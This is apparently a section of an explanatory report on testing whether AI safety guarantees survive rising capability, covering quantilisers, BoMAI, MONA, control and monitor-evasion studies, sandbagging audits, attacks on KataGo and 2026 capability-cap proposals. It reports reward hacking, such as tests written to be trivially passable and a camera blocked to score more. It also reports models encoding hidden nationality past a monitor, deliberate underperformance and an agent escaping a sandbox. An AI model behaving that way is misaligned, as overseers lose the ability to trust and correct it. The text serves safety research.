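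Carey tried quantilisers on three simple games, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing. In each game, an ordinary learning agent got a high proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy. In pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring. The quantilisers did better than these agents on the true reward in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the one game where the theorem applied. They learned the base distribution from recordings, so they only approximated the quantiliser in the theorem. How to train a quantiliser is still an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a newsletter by the research group Forethought.

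### An agent that plans only until the door opens

Designers can limit how far ahead a system plans instead of how selectively it chooses. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent they argue would not seek power in the outside world even if it became omniscient. This property is close to what Yudkowsky's omnipotence test requires.

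BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it prints on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. BoMAI tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. Its text may affect the world once the operator leaves, but that reward is already settled by then, so a plan to seize power later would not increase it.

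This works only if the agent is right about where its reward comes from. It could believe that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has observed. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into setting off events outside the room that lead someone to change the stored number.

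Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. The theory about tampering needs memory for the outside world as well as the room. If this takes ten extra cells and β is 0.1, the theory starts ten billion times less likely than one that covers only the room, other things being equal.

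They call a theory benign if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on how the agent's actions in that episode change the outside world. Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P(\text{from some episode on, the agent always plans with a benign theory}) = 1$$

So designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing a small enough β. The researchers also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes.

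The theorem assumes that the agent considers the true theory among others, that no information leaves the room during an episode and that nobody tampers with the computer. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this last assumption is thin. It comes from fairly successful game-playing programs, among which those for larger environments used more memory.

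Most of these assumptions are no less likely to hold for a more capable agent. The exception is the sealed room BoMAI depends on, since a more capable agent may find an unforeseen way to send a signal out of it. The agent would have a reason to do so if it could use the signal to raise its reward before the episode ended.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem holds only "from some episode on" and doesn't say when that episode comes. Until then, the only assurance is an informal argument that the agent will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The theorem also applies only to an agent of unlimited ability, and not to any agent that people can build. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

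An agent without goals in the outside world may also give bad advice. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its advice is right. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because operators can discover the errors and ask the agent to argue against its own proposals. Their view seems too optimistic if people act on an answer before anyone finds the error.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

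Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned short-sightedness into a practical training method. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Instead of maximising its total reward over time, a MONA agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises only

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

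Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but none to influence later states and rewards. It doesn't maximise later rewards, so a more capable agent has no more reason to set up a trick that would increase its reward later. But it does have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. An automatic judge rewarded valid, correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer. For example, if the program should recognise isosceles triangles and all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. With MONA, the model received a lower measured reward, but its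 programs did much better on thorough tests that it had not written. The comparison used ten training runs for each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer.

In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. In all five runs with ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It conveyed nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh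 one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form made no real difference.

The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before the training.

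The third experiment used a simple grid world where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but if the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole. If the honest solution took 10 steps and the trick took 30, for example, they would earn 0.90 and 1.70 points. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

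The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made each decision, and the overseer approved the rewritten application according to how well the copy did. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of the rewrite. Developers therefore have to reward plans that look good in advance, even when they could easily check which plans worked.

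MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious damage by itself. This requirement becomes harder to meet as systems improve, because a more capable system can do more in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say it is uncertain how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

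The MONA paper stresses that, even with suitable steps, the method guarantees nothing about behaviour. An agent might do the first half of a trick because that half looks useful in itself, and then be in a position to do the second. It may also have picked up other goals earlier in training.

### Will anyone keep the limit?

All these designs give up some performance. MONA, for example, misses good strategies that no overseer can recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably never have learned that move, because an overseer would not have seen the point of it. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how an expert would carry on after each action, the agent does at least as well as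 the expert, and if the approval reflects perfect foresight, the agent's choices are the best possible.

A company that accepts such a limit may fall behind one that doesn't, so competition may lead companies to relax it. They could easily do this gradually. A quantiliser with a base cost of 0.001 and q = 0.01 has a bound of 0.1. If the company halves q with every release, the bound is 1.6 after four releases and no longer rules out certain disaster. Each release would score better on the company's own measures, and the added risk might not be visible.

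The pressure to loosen the limit is likely to grow with capability, because a stronger system would gain more from searching further or planning longer. The theorem about quantilisers holds at any capability if q stays fixed, but people may be more likely to change q as systems improve, so in practice the guarantee may still depend on capability. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they consider monitoring a better first step. They want MONA to be ready for much stronger systems, but the developers of those systems would lose the most by giving up performance.

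The best reply is that a limit doesn't always reduce the performance that matters. In the programming experiment, the MONA models wrote better programs and scored worse only on the flawed measure. Past the peak that Gao and colleagues found, optimising less gives better answers. A company that can tell how good its products are has its own reasons to stop at that peak. This helps least with harms that nobody can detect, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

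A limit is also easier to enforce than a goal, because an inspector can check how many samples a system draws or how many steps its training looks ahead. A rule that binds every company would leave none at a disadvantage. Without such a rule, limits are most likely to last where extra performance is worth little. *When to use quantilization* suggests using the method for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. Farquhar and colleagues would consider MONA even for weaker systems when developers cannot tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

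## How can a guarantee be tested before the capabilities that would break it exist?

A developer who relies on a monitor or a sandbox needs to know whether it will still work with next year's system, but can't test it on a system that doesn't exist yet. For a theorem that covers every policy, only the assumptions need testing. Researchers therefore run stress tests, in which they deliberately try to make a guarantee's assumptions fail under conditions harsher than present use. It is hard to make those conditions harsh in the same way that a more capable system would.

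### Giving today's attacker an advantage

Testers can give a present-day attacker help that a stronger one could do without, such as a description of the safeguard, access to its internal workings or far more time. In a 2023 study of AI control, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and try to get hidden flaws past safeguards that included the weaker GPT-3.5 as a monitor. People who knew how the safeguards worked chose the strategy, so the attack combined GPT-4's programming skill with human planning.

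Extra time can make up for a weaker system's lack of skill if that system would eventually find the flaw. Suppose a future system would spot a certain flaw at once, while today's system finds it in one attempt out of 1,000. With 3,000 independent attempts, today's system finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. But if the attack needs an idea that today's system never has, more attempts don't help. For example, even if the exponential-time hypothesis is false, older programs could have worked on 3-SAT problems for centuries without anyone finding that out.

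In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) tested defences against an attacker with more computing time. They trained language models to sort text, for example into spam and ordinary email, and attacked them by adding a short string of text chosen to cause a mistake. They then trained the models on the attacked examples. When the attacker got three times as many rounds of search as it had used during that training, its success rate on movie reviews levelled off at around 50% against the smaller models and fell below 20% against the larger ones.

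This kind of test suits assumptions about a checker's strength or about errors in the trusted base. It provides much less information about goals, because it only gives the current system better tools and more time, and that system's successor may have picked up different aims in training.

### Weakening the checker

Testers can also widen the capability gap by using less capable overseers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment, later called sandwiching, on tasks where a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help. They never see the experts' answers, which the researchers use only for marking. The non-experts stand in for humanity at a time when AI knows more than any expert.

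Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with difficult exam questions and with questions about long texts that participants had too little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than either the model or people alone. Conversation is about the simplest form of oversight, so the result was mainly a baseline for better methods.

Debate is one such method. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges about a story that only the two debating models could read. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, an encouraging sign that debate may keep working as models improve.

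Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a weak model in 2023. They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained by weak} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its answers scores 72%, and the same model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the strong model has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model of about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's performance, but only with an extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers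 train their products.

In 2024, Wenkai Yang and colleagues tested strong models supervised by weaker ones, giving the strong models a second aim that conflicted with the one being supervised. The strong models could then behave as intended on questions within the supervisor's knowledge and misbehave on questions outside it. This problem tended to get worse as the capability gap between the two models grew.

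These experiments test the assumption that the checker is strong enough, but they use a weak model as an imperfect substitute for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's mistakes differ from people's, and that future systems may imitate human mistakes more easily. GPT-4's training data also included a lot of human writing relevant to its tasks, so the weak labels may have worked partly by drawing out knowledge it already had. On a task that no human has ever done well, a model would have no such knowledge to draw on.

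### Extending a trend

If a failure rate changes smoothly from weaker to stronger systems, developers can fit a curve and extend it, as Engels and colleagues did with their oversight games. Developers can backtest a forecasting method by fitting it to older models and checking its predictions against newer ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some predicted a test score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used it to predict the score.

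Backtesting cannot guard against a change in the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the growth that followed. A curve relating failures to capability, rather than to the date, might have stayed accurate, but anyone relying on it would still have had only about half the time they expected to prepare.

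Some apparent jumps come from running too few trials. Suppose the odds that an attack succeeds rise tenfold with each generation of models, giving success rates of 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. A tester who runs 50 trials on each generation will more likely than not see no successes in the first two. The third would typically produce four or five, and the fourth about 25. The tester would see a sudden change even though the odds rose steadily. Counting partial progress, such as the number of steps an attacker completes, can reveal the rise earlier.

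Other jumps may be real. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist a crude attack, then tested them against a cleverer one. The defence carried over to the second attack only in models with more than roughly 100 million parameters, so tests on smaller models would have suggested that it never carries over. That jump was an improvement, but the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened network is a less welcome example.

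Extrapolation also requires past failures to fit a curve to. Lean's kernel had too few previously recorded soundness bugs for anyone to predict those of July 2026.

### Keeping the safeguard and changing the system

The most direct way to test whether a safeguard works regardless of capability is to keep it unchanged and run it with systems of different strengths. If failures become more common as the systems improve, the claim is false. A flat failure rate is consistent with the claim, but only over the range tested. Vyas and Stoev ran a small test of this kind, using a flawed checker with weak and stronger models.

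A flat line may also mean that every system tested was too weak to reach the conditions where an assumption fails, as the poor learner was in the water tank example. Testers can reduce this problem by putting even weak systems in unusual conditions, for instance by starting the tank at 93 litres.

Luck in training can hide a trend across model sizes or create a false one. Howe and colleagues ran the same attacks on models of different sizes. Without special training, larger models generally resisted slightly better, but luck in training could outweigh a doubling of size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Comparing one small model with one large one could easily have suggested the opposite trend. After training on attacked examples, the larger models were more robust with one exception, though the results still followed no simple formula.

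Developers can also make a system stronger in more than one way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines how well monitors can read a model's reasoning as developers increase its thinking time, reinforcement learning or original training. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little harm. But a small model that thought for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable large model that thought briefly. A developer who had varied only thinking time would have concluded that monitoring improves with capability, and might not have expected a larger model to be harder to monitor.

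### Planting faults and looking for them

A search that finds nothing may mean that there is nothing to find or that the search was poor. Testers can tell the two apart by planting faults of their own. The computer scientist Harlan Mills suggested using this to estimate how many errors remain in a program. If testers plant S faults, and a search finds s of them along with n real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

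$$N \approx \frac{n\,S}{s}$$

Suppose testers plant 20 faults, and the search finds 15 of them along with 6 real ones. The search seems to catch three-quarters of all faults, so there were probably about 8 real ones, and about 2 have not been found.

The estimate is reliable only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but people can plant only faults they can think of. A search could find all 20 planted faults and still miss a kind of error that no one has imagined but a stronger system could recognise. The method can therefore show that a search was poor, but not that it found everything a much stronger system could find.

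Researchers can plant a bad goal as well as a bug, and doing so is one of the few ways to examine the assumption that a system's goals are as designed. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

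Someone who must certify a model through a chat window will probably do no better than that fourth team. The three successes are reassuring evidence that people can find a goal researchers deliberately trained into a model, but they don't show that people could find one that arose by accident or one that a much more capable model was trying to conceal.

### Systems that are already superhuman

AI systems have been better than people in a few narrow fields for years, so researchers can study superhuman skill directly in those fields. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a fixed copy of the program and use that copy to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

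Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary at Go. Its main attack led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe and then lost entirely. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to win without a computer's help. Giving KataGo much more time to think made the attack less reliable but did not stop it.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three of the defences that followed: training KataGo on positions from the attack, repeating rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring attack.

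A monitor that is better than people on average may still be easy to fool. The Go program KataGo was far better than people but had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. KataGo's defences worked much better against the old attack than against a new one, so a test of a repaired monitor has to include a new search for attacks.

Defending a system is easier in Go than in the real world in one respect, because the rules are complete and no player can act outside them. But Wang's adversary could train indefinitely against a frozen copy of its target, an advantage that the owner of a real-world monitor may be able to deny an attacker. Go also cannot test a specification or a world model, since both are exact in the game.

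### When a system does not try its best

KataGo always plays to win, but a language model in a safety test might perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might sandbag to avoid restrictions or retraining. It might also sandbag unintentionally because of a mistake in its training, or because somebody trained it to deceive evaluators.

Sandbagging would undermine most of the tests above. An attacking model that deliberately underperforms makes a sandbox look more secure than it is, and leads forecasters who rely on its scores to underestimate future capabilities. A bug-finding model could report the faults it recognises as planted and leave a real one unreported.

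In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that deliberately underperform. A red team prepared five language models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. It knew neither the passwords nor how the red team had trained the models.

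In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average two and a half. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbaggers.

Reading the answers failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the output of a genuinely weaker model. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But they also gave false alarms in response to normal models' odd habits, so the blue team found it hard to know when to trust them.

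In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance. The team found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, because this training sometimes improved the normal models too.

Removing sandbagging, where a model hides a skill during testing, is easier than detecting it. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of dangerous skills, and 70% after training on one example. An evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model was hiding the skill or simply learned the format of the questions, but can use the 70% score to decide on safeguards in either case. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

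The method has limits that matter for stronger systems. Training worked only with examples from the test on which the model was sandbagging, so evaluators have to know which skill to look for. They also need a correct example. A stronger model supplied the examples in the study, but nobody can supply one for a task that only the tested system can do. Models that underperform until given a password may also be easier to correct than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Both sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a single blue team examined them, so the study doesn't provide a reliable detection rate.

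Developers can run stress tests that don't depend on a model's willingness to attack. They can have people plan the attack, as in the study with GPT-4, or train the attacker directly to succeed and keep the attacks that work, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Writing the assumptions down

With so many partial tests, someone has to track which assumption each one supports. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides safety cases into claims, evidence, and arguments connecting them.

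A safety case is most useful for a guarantee if it also states in advance what would make its owner give up each assumption. Suppose a company claims that its AI coding agent cannot send the company's source code to outsiders. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's computer has no network connection | Inspection, and attempts to connect from inside | Anyone adds a connection |
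| The kernel keeps the agent out of other programs' memory | A proof, and the chip maker's documentation | Someone finds a flaw in the chip, or the company changes the chip |
| A monitor catches 95% of leaks hidden in the agent's finished work | Planted leaks that the current agent wrote | The company changes the agent, or the rate drops below 95% |

If the company installs a stronger agent, it can keep the evidence in the first two rows, though it might check the chip more carefully for flaws. It has to collect the evidence in the third row again, because the new agent may be better at hiding leaks. The table separates the assumptions that depend on the agent's capability from those that don't.

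Safety cases are hard to maintain when systems change often. A conventional safety case stays largely settled until the design changes, because engineers specify each part in advance and know how it behaves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that further training or new instructions can change its risks. Many companies also build products on another company's model, which may change without notice and leave them with evidence about a model their customers no longer use.

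The paper recommends connecting each claim to ongoing measurements, so that the safety case is updated when the results change. This works for the monitor's catch rate, as long as someone keeps planting leaks. It cannot reveal a failure that no measurement detects, such as a new kind of leak that the monitor always misses and nobody has thought to plant.

Safety cases also do not make weak evidence stronger. A careful argument that a model lacks a dangerous skill is only as reliable as the test of that skill, and sandbagging could make every score on that test too low. A safety case does let a critic point to the exact row that is wrong.

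### Staying within the tested range

A developer with good evidence about systems up to a certain capability level can decide not to go beyond it. The guarantee may still depend on capability, but that doesn't matter as long as capability stays within the tested range. For this to work, somebody must be able to measure capability and enforce the limit.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) describes the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models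 do.

Altman and Brockman said that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and says that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

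The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of writing before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next at position i, then over N positions

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

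A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in prediction underlies most of the progress in AI. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements so that others could compare.

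Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

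| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but puts no upper limit on its capability. This is a serious objection to relying on loss to stay within a tested range, which requires an upper limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's own graph.

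Kaplan's second objection, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, so the paper recommends that skilled outside auditors inspect the training.

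The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit meant to keep systems within the tested range could make the assumption about their goals less likely to hold.

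Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models of equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would roughly double the time before systems left the tested range, but would not stop them from leaving it. Companies would also put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict, so progress might slow less than that.

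Larsen and colleagues support a cap anyway, because a delay is useful and companies could add further limits later. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then broke or relaxed the limit, capability could rise very quickly, skipping the intermediate systems on which developers might have learned that a safeguard was starting to fail.

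Earlier laws have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other ways of improving their models, such as letting them reason for longer.

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies. The evasion test is the most relevant to a guarantee that relies on a monitor, because the guarantee assumes the model can't evade it. A model might also have the most reason to deliberately underperform on this test. An auditor would therefore have to train the model to do its best before believing a low score, and leave a margin for later improvements in the model's tools and instructions.

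A company can also limit how soon it uses a new system. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. For comparison, the blue team in the sandbagging study spent 240 person-hours, about seven and a half working days for four people, looking for a single kind of deception in five models far weaker than those of 2026, and it misclassified three of them.
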